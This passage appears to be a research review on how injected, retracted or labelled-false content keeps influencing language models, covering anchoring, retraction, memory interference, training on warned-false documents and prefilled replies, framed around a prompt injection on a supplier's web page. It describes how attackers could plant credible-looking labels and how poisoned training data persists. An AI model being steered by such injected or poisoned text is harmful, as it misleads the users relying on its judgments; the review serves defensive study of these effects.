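The researchers then ranked the connections between parts of each network by how much they contributed to the shift. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections unchanged, and replaced everything else with activations from the run that included the number. If the answer still looked like the control answer, those connections accounted for the shift. With low numbers, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference in the basic Qwen model, but only 41% in the chat-trained Llama.

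The connections that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Most ran from one attention component to another. Within each model, about two thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high numbers, and those found with one kind of number worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that each model has a common route for irrelevant numbers, whether they are low or high.

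Chat training changes that route somewhat. When the researchers applied the ranking from the chat-trained Qwen model to the base model, recovery with low numbers fell from 92% to 29%. A developer who blocks such a route would therefore have to check it again after further training. Nobody told these models to disregard the number, so the study shows how irrelevant content gets into an answer, but not whether disavowing that content would block the route.

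### How fast a prompt fades

Injected text can also lose influence as more text follows it. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, and compared the model's activations along the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts.

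After *t* tokens of the passage, the remaining difference was roughly proportional to *t*^(−*α*). In trained models, *α* was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, a passage ten times as long leaves a quarter of the difference, and one a hundred times as long leaves 6%. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks of the same design, where *α* was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

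A prompt's influence fades mainly because of dilution. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would get a share of *P*/(*P* + *t*), which shrinks as the text grows. When Xiang boosted attention to the prompt to compensate, most of the fading disappeared, but the model became worse at predicting text. The prompt's influence can survive dilution for a while through later tokens that have absorbed it. In the deeper layers of untrained networks, almost all of the difference that two prompts still made late in the text travelled this way, and training weakened this route. The rate of fading hardly depended on how different the prompts were. Two unrelated sentences produced a larger initial difference than two sentences that differed in one word, but it faded about as fast.

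Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference eventually shrinks almost as fast as 1/*t*. For trained models, though, the constant in the proof is too large for the result to give a useful limit on the difference at the lengths measured.

These findings don't show that an injected line becomes harmless after a few pages. Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the measurements of fading used models without chat training, and the passages were unrelated to the prompts. An assistant ranking suppliers goes back to what it read about X, and models are good at finding text that a task calls for. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B was perfectly accurate at retrieving a number from a single sentence placed at random in a 32,000-token context.

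The fading also applies only when the later text is the same in both runs. In normal use, the model writes that text itself, and the prompt shapes it. When Xiang let small models write freely, a simple classifier reading their latest output eventually could no longer identify a prompt's details, wording or genre. But after 512 tokens it could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Each new word followed text already in that language, so the model no longer needed the prompt to stay in it. For the same reason, a note that X "looks like the strongest option" could keep affecting the output after the direct effect of the line that prompted it has faded.

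### When rejected text can count for nothing

The architecture makes lingering influence possible, but it doesn't make it inevitable. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives a formula for what happens to attention's output when one token disappears and the other weights grow to fill the gap. If the token has weight *a* and value *v*, and the output with it included is *o*, then removing it changes the output by

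*a*(*o* − *v*) / (1 − *a*)

The change is close to zero if the token gets almost no attention, or if its value is close to what the model would have computed without it. A model would behave as if X's line had never been there if it gave negligible weight to the line, and to any information from the line carried in later text, wherever they affected the ranking.

A model could learn to give an injected line less weight after rejecting it. If the rejection comes late, the line's keys are already fixed, so the model can reduce their weight only by forming different queries or by adding new keys that match better. Discounting the line may be easier if the model recognises the injection while still reading it, because the vectors for the rest of the page can then reflect that recognition too.

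Training seems to help. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on problems with withdrawn evidence substantially improved its answers to other problems of the same kind, but improved its answers to different kinds only modestly and unevenly. A model that handles one kind of retraction well may therefore still need testing on other kinds, and the size of any lingering influence has to be measured case by case.

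## Facts that are withdrawn, overwritten or labelled false

When someone withdraws a fact, a language model can wrongly keep a conclusion that depended on it (continued influence) or wrongly drop a conclusion that other facts still support. In tests so far, models have mostly made the second error.

### Giving up answers that are still right

Park and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question from a set of facts. A second message then withdrew some of the facts, without calling them false, and repeated the question. The earlier conversation, including the model's first answer, stayed in the context. The remaining facts supported the same correct answer in half of the cases and a different one in the other half.

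The problems came from four sets. The selection task is to choose a candidate by priority or, if that isn't possible, by score. In an example from bAbI, an older set of reading exercises, Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the question is where she is now. Withdrawing the statement about the kitchen doesn't change the answer, but withdrawing the one about the garden changes it to the kitchen. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems. If Anne is blue and kind, and all blue people and all kind people are quiet, Anne is still quiet after "Anne is blue" is withdrawn. If "Anne is kind" is withdrawn too, the right answer to whether she is quiet is "Unknown".

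The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, the models wrote a short chain of thought before their second answer.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
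| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Nearly every first answer on the selection task was right, so the errors in the "should stay" column are correct answers that the models changed, which happened in 53% of cases. When a new answer was needed, the models got it right 93% of the time, so they kept an outdated answer in at most 7% of those cases.

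Even the 93% is less impressive than it looks, because a model could be right every time the answer should change by always crossing out the candidate who lost priority and picking the better of the other two. It would then be wrong every time the answer should stay the same. OLMo-3-7B came close to this pattern, with 98.9% accuracy when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay the same. On the two logic tasks, a model could get the same result by answering "Unknown" after every withdrawal.

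Not all models behaved this way. Qwen3-32B kept the right candidate in 97.8% of the cases where it should have, Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1%, and Qwen3-14B in only 17.1%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

### Returns to the old answer

If a withdrawn fact still influenced a model, the model would tend to repeat its old answer on problems where the answer should change. Park and colleagues don't break down the errors on these problems by what the models answered, and their printed examples include both an error that repeats the old answer and one that doesn't. In one FOLIO problem, they withdrew the premise that the last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. Gemma-3-4B should then have answered "Unknown" to the claim that the games were not in Tokyo, but it kept its old answer, "False". In a ProofWriter example, three models changed their answer from "True" to "False" when the right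 answer was "Unknown", treating a statement that had lost its support as if it had been refuted.

One model's scores look like continued influence. When Gemma-3-4B reasoned before answering the selection task, it was right in 97.5% of the cases where the answer should stay the same but only 43.2% of those where it should change. A model that usually stuck with its first choice would score like this. The bAbI results might include similar cases that the scores don't show, since a model that misses "kitchen" could be repeating "garden", answering "Unknown" or naming another room.

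The study also lacks a control model that only ever saw the remaining facts. It compares second answers only with first answers. This hardly matters for the selection task, because picking the highest of three numbers is easy. But the models initially got only 53% to 63% of the logic problems right, so the withdrawal probably did not cause all of their later errors.

### Getting models to reconsider

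Reasoning helped a good deal on the selection task, but it sometimes contained the same mistake. In one example, S scored 837, X scored 774 and U scored 701. After S lost priority, Gemma-3-27B correctly wrote that the highest scorer should win, but then excluded S altogether and wrote that X "has the highest score at 774".

Instructions had less effect. Park and colleagues told five of the models, for example, to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. Across the four tasks, this type of instruction raised accuracy where the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate. The selection task showed the largest gain, 8.6 points, but general advice produced a gain of 7.0 points there, so little of the improvement came from telling the models what to reconsider.

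The researchers also tested whether the first answer was keeping models from revising it. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to that answer, which should have made correct revisions more likely if the answer was getting in the way. Instead, accuracy on cases where the answer should change fell by about one point on three tasks and by 16.4 points on bAbI. This is only weak evidence against continued influence, because later tokens can still pass on information from the old answer, and because the blocked and unblocked runs started from separately generated first answers.

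Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) worked far better. After training on problems from the same set, five models improved on problems where the answer should stay the same, by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points depending on the task. Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 99.8% on the selection task. Training on the selection task alone raised the same measure by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. The models may have learned a rule for each kind of problem rather than a general way to check what still holds.

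### Old values that newer ones replace

Facts also go out of date without anyone retracting them. A price may change several times during a negotiation, and the assistant needs the latest one. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when older information disrupts memory for newer information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested for this effect in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

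Their prompt is a long list of updates to 46 categories in mixed order. "Visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to tools and landforms in between. At the end, the model has to give the latest value for each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400, and accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against its logarithm:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log *n*

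Here *n* is the number of updates, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Going from 4 updates to 40 therefore lowers the score by about as many points as going from 40 to 400. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window made no significant difference. People doing comparable tasks get worse at first and then level off.

At first, most wrong answers were values that the same category had recently held. With more updates, the wrong answers shifted to older values, and eventually many were values that had never appeared. This is fairly direct evidence that the old values interfere.

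A test that held the prompt's length constant is harder to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two of the 46 categories but fell below 5% when asked about all of them. The drop can't be due to length, or to the old values alone, because the prompt contained the same number of old values in both versions.

Wang and Sun then inserted instructions to forget, such as "Forget all the previous updates to visual art", after most of the outdated values had appeared. At 100 updates, the instruction improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. It also made errors cluster around the values just before it, but only in the categories it named. The instruction seems to have partly directed the models to the values it was supposed to make them forget.

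A fake exchange worked much better. The researchers inserted a question asking for the current values, an invented assistant reply giving some, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The model apparently treated everything before the fake reply as a finished task. However, the exchange also weakens the influence of earlier information that the model still needs, and accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

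Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used nearly the same design to compare 39 models. They gave each model a list and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they gave the first value correctly 25% of the time, but the latest only 3%. Every model did better on questions about the first value. In experiments with people, by contrast, new information usually displaces old.

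Reasoning models were not generally better at giving the latest values. OpenAI's o1 recalled first values among 300 perfectly, but ranked 35th of the 39 models overall at giving the latest. Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well at both, so reasoning models can avoid this weakness. Unlike Wang and Sun, Chattaraj and Raj found no significant benefit from size in giving the latest value. They suggest this is partly because their sample included more models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

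Chattaraj and Raj also report that more than 97% of incorrect retrievals carried no signal of uncertainty. This figure appears to pool errors from 54 models, including 15 that did not complete the main comparison, and to count only an explicit refusal as a signal. In 42.5% of the errors about latest values, the model gave no value, which a user would probably notice. In another 56.1%, it gave an outdated value from the right category, which could mislead the buyer because an old price for X looks just like a current one.

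Both studies are about superseded facts, which were correct when they appeared. A model may set aside a false claim from an injected page more easily because the claim was never correct. Neither study involves the model disavowing a fact, either. They do show that earlier values can still influence a model's output after it receives a later value or an instruction to forget the earlier ones.

### Misleading a model and correcting it

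A correction might also be weaker than the false claim it answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how easily peer pressure misleads a model with how easily it corrects one. Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw answers from six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In other conditions, all six chose the right answer or all six chose the same wrong one.

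| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers | All peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split peers | All peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Overall, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful changes by 19. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which limits how much its peers can help. The baseline also adds to the gap because it gave the right answer three votes and each wrong answer one, so moving to six wrong votes is a bigger change than moving to six right ones.

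The results for individual models also don't support a general rule. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. With Mistral-7B, peers that were right had the larger effect. The asymmetry in the average comes mostly from Qwen and Llama, and Qwen's share largely reflects how often the split peers had already corrected the model.

More reasoning did not reliably solve the problem either. A chain of thought reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and a prompt to reflect and then revise made models less likely to change any answer, including wrong ones. A defence that makes an assistant change its answers less often will block some corrections as well as some false claims. The experiment included no retractions, so it doesn't show how much of a peer's influence would survive one.

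### No warehouse fire yet

A search found no direct replication of the warehouse fire experiment on language models. The questions in the studies above are about the fact or conclusion that changed (who should be chosen, where Mary is, what the latest value is). None of the studies withdraws a cause and then tests the model with a question about something that cause would explain, such as why the smoke was oily. In people, withdrawn information has its strongest and most reliable influence on questions of this kind. It is therefore unknown whether language models also go back to a retracted cause when nothing else explains an event. Their tendency to discard too much in selection and logic problems does not rule this out.

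### Labels that fail in training

False claims can also enter a model through training rather than through its context, and an explicit warning may then do almost nothing. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, wrote documents about six invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several sentences saying the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it. Then they fine-tuned a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on the documents, one claim at a time.

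Fifty questions per claim measured the model's belief. Some were open-ended, some had a gap to fill, and some checked that the model wasn't just repeating a sentence. Before training, the model's answers reflected belief in the claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings, close to the 92.4% after training on the same documents without warnings. Placing a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not prevent the effect. In a smaller model, labels that called the claims fictional or gave them a 3% probability of being true also failed to prevent it.

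Adding the true version of events to the warnings, for instance that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief to 39.9%. Replacing a false claim with a true one also helps people, although the resemblance may be superficial. Putting the negation in the same sentence as the claim worked best. Belief was 0% after training on documents saying that Ed Sheeran did not win, and 7% after training on documents saying that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was not a dentist. Much of the 7% came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model still wrote "dentist" even though it denied in open answers that Holloway was one.

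The models can learn that such a claim is false, but they don't reliably retain this. Mayne and colleagues trained a smaller model on documents reporting that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with repeated warnings that the report was false, and added chat answers that denied the eruption. The model learned to deny it while still predicting the documents as well as a model that believed them. When the researchers removed the chat answers and continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again. They conclude that training favours the solution in which the model treats the claim as true, but leave the reason for future work.

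The same documents had much less effect when the researchers put them in the model's context. The belief rate was then 15.3%, against 2.5% without any documents. Both rates use the same belief measure, but the 12.8-point gap doesn't isolate residual influence, because the 15.3% may include answers from runs in which the model never rejected the claim. The 2.5% also comes from a model with no documents in its context. A better control would supply articles of the same length about Ed Sheeran that never mention a medal. If the gap came mostly from fill-in questions, it might reflect copied wording, as with the dentist, rather than a belief that would affect other decisions.

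The training result matters to developers who might train a model on past injections marked as things it must not obey. Mayne and colleagues tried something close to this, training models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, with a warning that the model should not respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B picked up the bad behaviour about as much as it did from the conversations without the warning, though other models did not always do so.

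### A right answer and a wrong decision

A model that has learned a false fact can also go through a correction, pass a quiz on the fact and still fail at a task that depends on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with models trained on the true statements in the same places. They then tested both kinds of model in a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. It still picks the right city if one answer is wrong. The program never changes, so it can pick a different city only if the model's answers differ.

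Training on false facts affected direct answers far more than outcomes in the game. In eight models, the false capital beat the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the program landed on the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true facts. An auditor who looked only at direct answers would have overestimated the effect on decisions in the game.

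The opposite error appeared after correction. Tian and Rizoiu took models whose training had replaced the true capitals with false ones, and trained them further on the true statements. These models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program found it on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. With models that had never learned the false capitals but received the same further training, the program found the right capital on 88.4% of boards.

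That is a large difference from the control, but it doesn't show a preference for the falsehood. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, while random guessing would have picked it about 103 times. The corrected models also did badly on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together, where believing either one should give the same answer. They got 39.1% of these right, against 86.1% for the controls. Training on falsehoods and then on corrections seems to have damaged their ability to answer this kind of question.

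The result comes from one model and three runs. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, and the corrected models sometimes did better than the controls and sometimes worse. A similar collapse may not follow every correction, and may not happen at all when the false claim was only ever in the context.

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training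 on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. The other eight gave a different number, such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed them.

The researchers also asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure is 24, below both thresholds. As training continued, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96. The models had largely stopped repeating 183 but still treated the figure as large. The posts don't account for all of these errors, because models trained on neutral text also got 68 of the 96 checks wrong.

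## Numbers and descriptions a model is told to ignore

A number can influence an estimate without appearing in it, as 183 may have done in the bushfire answers. Anchoring research offers a way to measure that influence. Related experiments test what happens when someone tells a model to disregard an outcome, a personal detail or a tool's description.

### Measuring the pull of a number

The *anchoring index* divides the shift in the answer by the shift in the anchor:

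anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, applied it to questions such as how many fjords Norway has. The model first says whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, then gives its own estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low anchor of 500 produces a median estimate of 1,000 and a high anchor of 2,500 produces one of 1,600. The index is then

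(1,600 − 1,000) / (2,500 − 500) = 600 / 2,000 = 0.3

An anchoring index of 0 means the answers are the same after both anchors, and 1 means they differ by as much as the anchors do. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

The index needs two anchors because any added text can disturb an answer. If the model estimates 1,000 fjords with no anchor and 1,400 after either anchor, an experimenter who tried only the high anchor would mistake the rise of 400 for anchoring. With both anchors, the index is 0, because the extra question changed the answer but the number in it made no difference. (A test of injected recommendations can similarly pair a line praising supplier X with one criticising it.) Huang and colleagues lose part of this advantage by taking the absolute value of each question's index, so a model whose answers move away from the anchors also counts as anchored.

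### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran the test on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions the median index was exactly 0, so the model typically gave the answer it knew despite the anchor. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor.

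In half of the runs, the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias. This didn't reduce the bias. With no assigned personality, the index for invented quantities was 0.95 without the announcement and 1.01 with it. The same kind of announcement had a large effect in Bose's version of the Asch experiment, where a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Naming the experiment in the prompt raised the share of trials in which the model followed the group from 0% to 83.3%.

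Bose tested only one model and asked it no questions to which it knew a rough answer, the kind on which anchoring in people is best documented. A separate study by Owusu and Feldman, summarised by Owusu and colleagues, partly fills this gap. It found that models with low confidence were open to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong resisted them. A firm answer of its own therefore seems to protect a model, whether or not that answer is right.

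Experimenters looking for residual influence should ask the model questions that the page doesn't settle. If X's page lists a price of £40 a unit, asking the assistant for X's price will probably reveal nothing, whatever effect the injected line had. Asking how reliable X's deliveries will be in winter is a better test because nothing on the page settles it.

### When using the number is reasonable

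Bose objects that if a prompt gives one number and the model has no other information about the quantity, repeating that number may be the most sensible answer.

The index itself can't answer this. Suppose a model gives the number in the prompt a weight of *w* and its own guess a weight of 1 − *w*:

estimate = *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × own guess

The model's own guess is the same after both anchors, so subtracting one estimate from the other cancels it out, and the index equals *w*. An index of 0.95 means that the anchor got 95% of the weight. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much weight the anchor should have had.

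One experiment in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, varies the stated source of the anchor. Jhang took 50 factual questions and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the index (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.02 for "random" numbers and 0.49 for "reliable" ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was −0.03 and 0.43. The models could be moved on these questions, but numbers labelled as random hardly moved them, which is much how a sensible person would respond.

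The results for the other models are less informative. Gemini 3.8 Flash barely responded to either label when set to reason at length. Qwen3-8B appeared to follow random numbers more than reliable ones, but its results varied so much between questions that this could be due to chance. Most of these comparisons were also descriptive rather than planned tests.

The objection is therefore right about Bose's invented quantities, and those results shouldn't count as evidence of a bias. It doesn't apply when a plainly irrelevant sentence changes a model's answers. In another test, Huang and colleagues began questions with an irrelevant sentence, such as one giving the number a slot machine had stopped on. This substantially changed the answers to some questions, from 5% to 67.5% of them depending on the model. The objection is also weaker when the user has told the model to ignore the number. Lou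 and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared answers after high and low hints and found that 151 of 162 differences were in the direction of the hints. According to Jhang, this anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the hint.

The good performance of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is only partly reassuring about prompt injection, because they relied on a label giving the number's source, and an attacker can write that label too. For example, an attacker could write on X's page that independent auditors measured its on-time delivery at 99%.

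### Longer reasoning

Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 had an average index of 0.28, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o and up to 0.62 for the smallest models. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause. Telling two smaller models to think carefully about the question had almost no effect.

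*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models from four families, matching each reasoning model with a sibling that doesn't reason or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The anchoring questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The anchor moved answers in the expected direction in all seven models, by an average of 16.3% of the width of the answer scale. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift.

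The test of reasoning length was weak. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, and two other models often ignored the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned more as its limit rose, from nothing to an average of 620 tokens. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. Kraishan also compared anchored questions with unanchored ones, rather than high anchors with low ones, so part of the 16.3% could come from the added comparison question.

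Telling the models to restate every number before answering did slightly better. Anchoring fell on all five questions, by an average of 1.5% of the scale. That is less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and with only five questions it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Still, the result is mildly encouraging for disavowals, which usually have to repeat what they reject, because repeating the anchor didn't strengthen its effect here.

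### Setting an outcome aside

None of Kraishan's prompts told the models to ignore the anchor, but Jhang's experiment on hindsight bias included an instruction of this kind. *Hindsight bias* is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

Jhang used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In the control, the model estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In two other versions, the prompt revealed the outcome and asked what the model would have predicted beforehand. One of these also told the model to ignore the outcome and judge from the situation alone. The table gives the average difference from the control in percentage points. I calculated the middle column by adding two differences that Jhang reports.

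| Model | Outcome revealed, no instruction | Outcome revealed, told to set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | +49.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +46.4 | −7.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +46.0 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, less reasoning | +9.0 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.8 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, more reasoning | −3.1 | −4.0 |

The instruction removed the whole upward shift wherever there was a large one. No other "ignore this" instruction in these studies worked as well, though the shifts of nearly 50 points may make it look more effective than it was. When Jhang revealed an outcome and simply asked how likely it was, GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100%. Without the instruction, it may often have been answering that same question instead of trying and failing to reconstruct an earlier prediction.

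With the instruction, five of the six averages were below the control, so the models may have overcorrected. But Jhang planned the test to detect a remaining upward shift, so the evidence for a downward shift is weaker, and the one for Gemini with less reasoning could be chance. Jhang also didn't test the instruction without revealing an outcome, so the different wording of the question could have lowered the estimates by itself.

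The result for gpt-oss-120B also depended on the answer format. Its average matched the control when it gave a single estimate. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights, the outcome the model was supposed to ignore raised its average by 6.2 points.

### Ignoring who someone is

Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving an average close to the control. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, avoided this by measuring how far each answer was from its own control. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan, in versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a control that left out both. The table shows the average absolute difference from the control in the log-odds of answering "yes".

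| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Given a version without them, told to imagine never having seen the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave when it really didn't know. If the control answer were evenly split between "yes" and "no", a distance of 1.34 could raise the chance of "yes" from 50% to 79%, and a distance of 2.49 could raise it to 92%.

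The instructions did reduce the differences between groups overall, although both models still favoured Black people after being told to ignore race. With the redacted version, neither race nor gender significantly predicted the answers any more. An auditor who only compared the groups with each other would have concluded that this prompt had worked, even though the answers were still far from the control.

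In some individual decisions, the bias reversed. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95.

Some of the distance may come from the instruction itself rather than from residual influence of race and gender. A prompt that mentions discrimination can make a model more inclined to say "yes" to anyone, and both models did say "yes" more often when told to ignore these details. Separating the two effects would require giving the same instruction with a description that never contained the details. The cause matters less to a loan applicant, since the decision has changed either way.

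### A tool description the model should treat as cosmetic

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* tested an instruction about wording. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each tool call, they rated how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 to 7. They could also call a tool that was described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state but did nothing for the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after a model used this tool.

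The tool's description caused most of the drop in ratings. When the tool kept its description but returned a more neutral message, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

In further runs, the system prompt told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat language about strain as cosmetic. No submission succeeded, so no progress could have justified a lower rating. Grok 4's ratings still fell by 1.12 points after it used the tool, compared with 1.38 without the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.41 points, compared with 1.52, though the 2.41 figure depends on how the analysis weights one unusual run. A neutral status-checking tool also lowered the ratings, by 0.57 points for Grok and 0.30 for Gemini, so the wording accounts for only part of the drop, especially for Grok.

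It is hard to call a rating of 3 wrong and a rating of 5 right, so the models had no obvious answer of their own. That may be why the wording still had an effect, so the result may not carry over to questions with a checkable answer.

GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely under the instruction to allow a reliable comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 called it about 30 times across ten runs without the instruction and never with it, so there were no before-and-after ratings to compare. The tool's description was still in the model's context, though, and its average rating over the whole task was 3.53. This is closer to the 3.65 it gave with only the neutral tool than to the 3.01 it gave with the relief tool and no instruction.

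Opus lost nothing by avoiding the tool, because the tool was useless. An assistant that refused to open supplier X's page would also avoid the injected line, but it would have to rank X without knowing its prices.

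## Inserted answers and reasoning steps, and the limits of self-correction

An assistant can choose not to open a web page, but it can't avoid text that someone has already inserted into its own reply or reasoning. Unlike a tool message, this text isn't marked by its position as coming from outside the assistant.

### Flagging a prefill and following it

To study prefills, Wang and colleagues needed questions where they could tell whether the inserted text had changed the answer. They generated 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each one in seven wordings. They kept a question only if the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. These stable preferences serve as the control.

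The researchers inserted the opposing view at the start of the answer (about 25 words, stopping mid-sentence), in the model's thinking, or as a complete earlier reply, after which a scripted user asked for one final answer. GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text, which counted as resistance. Only after the model had answered did the researchers ask whether all of its earlier text was its own. It had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. For Opus, the two measures often disagreed:

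| Place of the inserted text | Opus flagged it but followed it | Opus resisted it but did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |

Opus never flagged text that it had written itself, so a tendency to flag text indiscriminately doesn't explain the 28%. Across all the models, places and directions tested, how accurately a model detected prefills was almost uncorrelated with how often it resisted them (a correlation of 0.08).

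Flagging a prefill and resisting it also depend on different features of the text. When another model rewrote the prefill in its own style, the odds that Opus flagged it rose nearly fivefold, but Opus's resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text argued against Opus's preference. This is partly built into the measure, because resisting a prefill that agrees with Opus would mean giving up its own stable choice.

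Opus had already finished its answer when it was asked about authorship, so the 28% doesn't mean that it disowned the text and then followed it anyway. It may have noticed the prefill only when asked, or worked it out from the finished conversation. About half of its explanations for why it thought someone had inserted an earlier reply cited a contradiction between that reply and its later answer, which suggests that it sometimes relied on the finished conversation. There would be no contradiction if Opus had gone along with the reply, so resisting it probably helped Opus detect it in these cases. The study therefore doesn't show how a disavowal affects the text that follows it.

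### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

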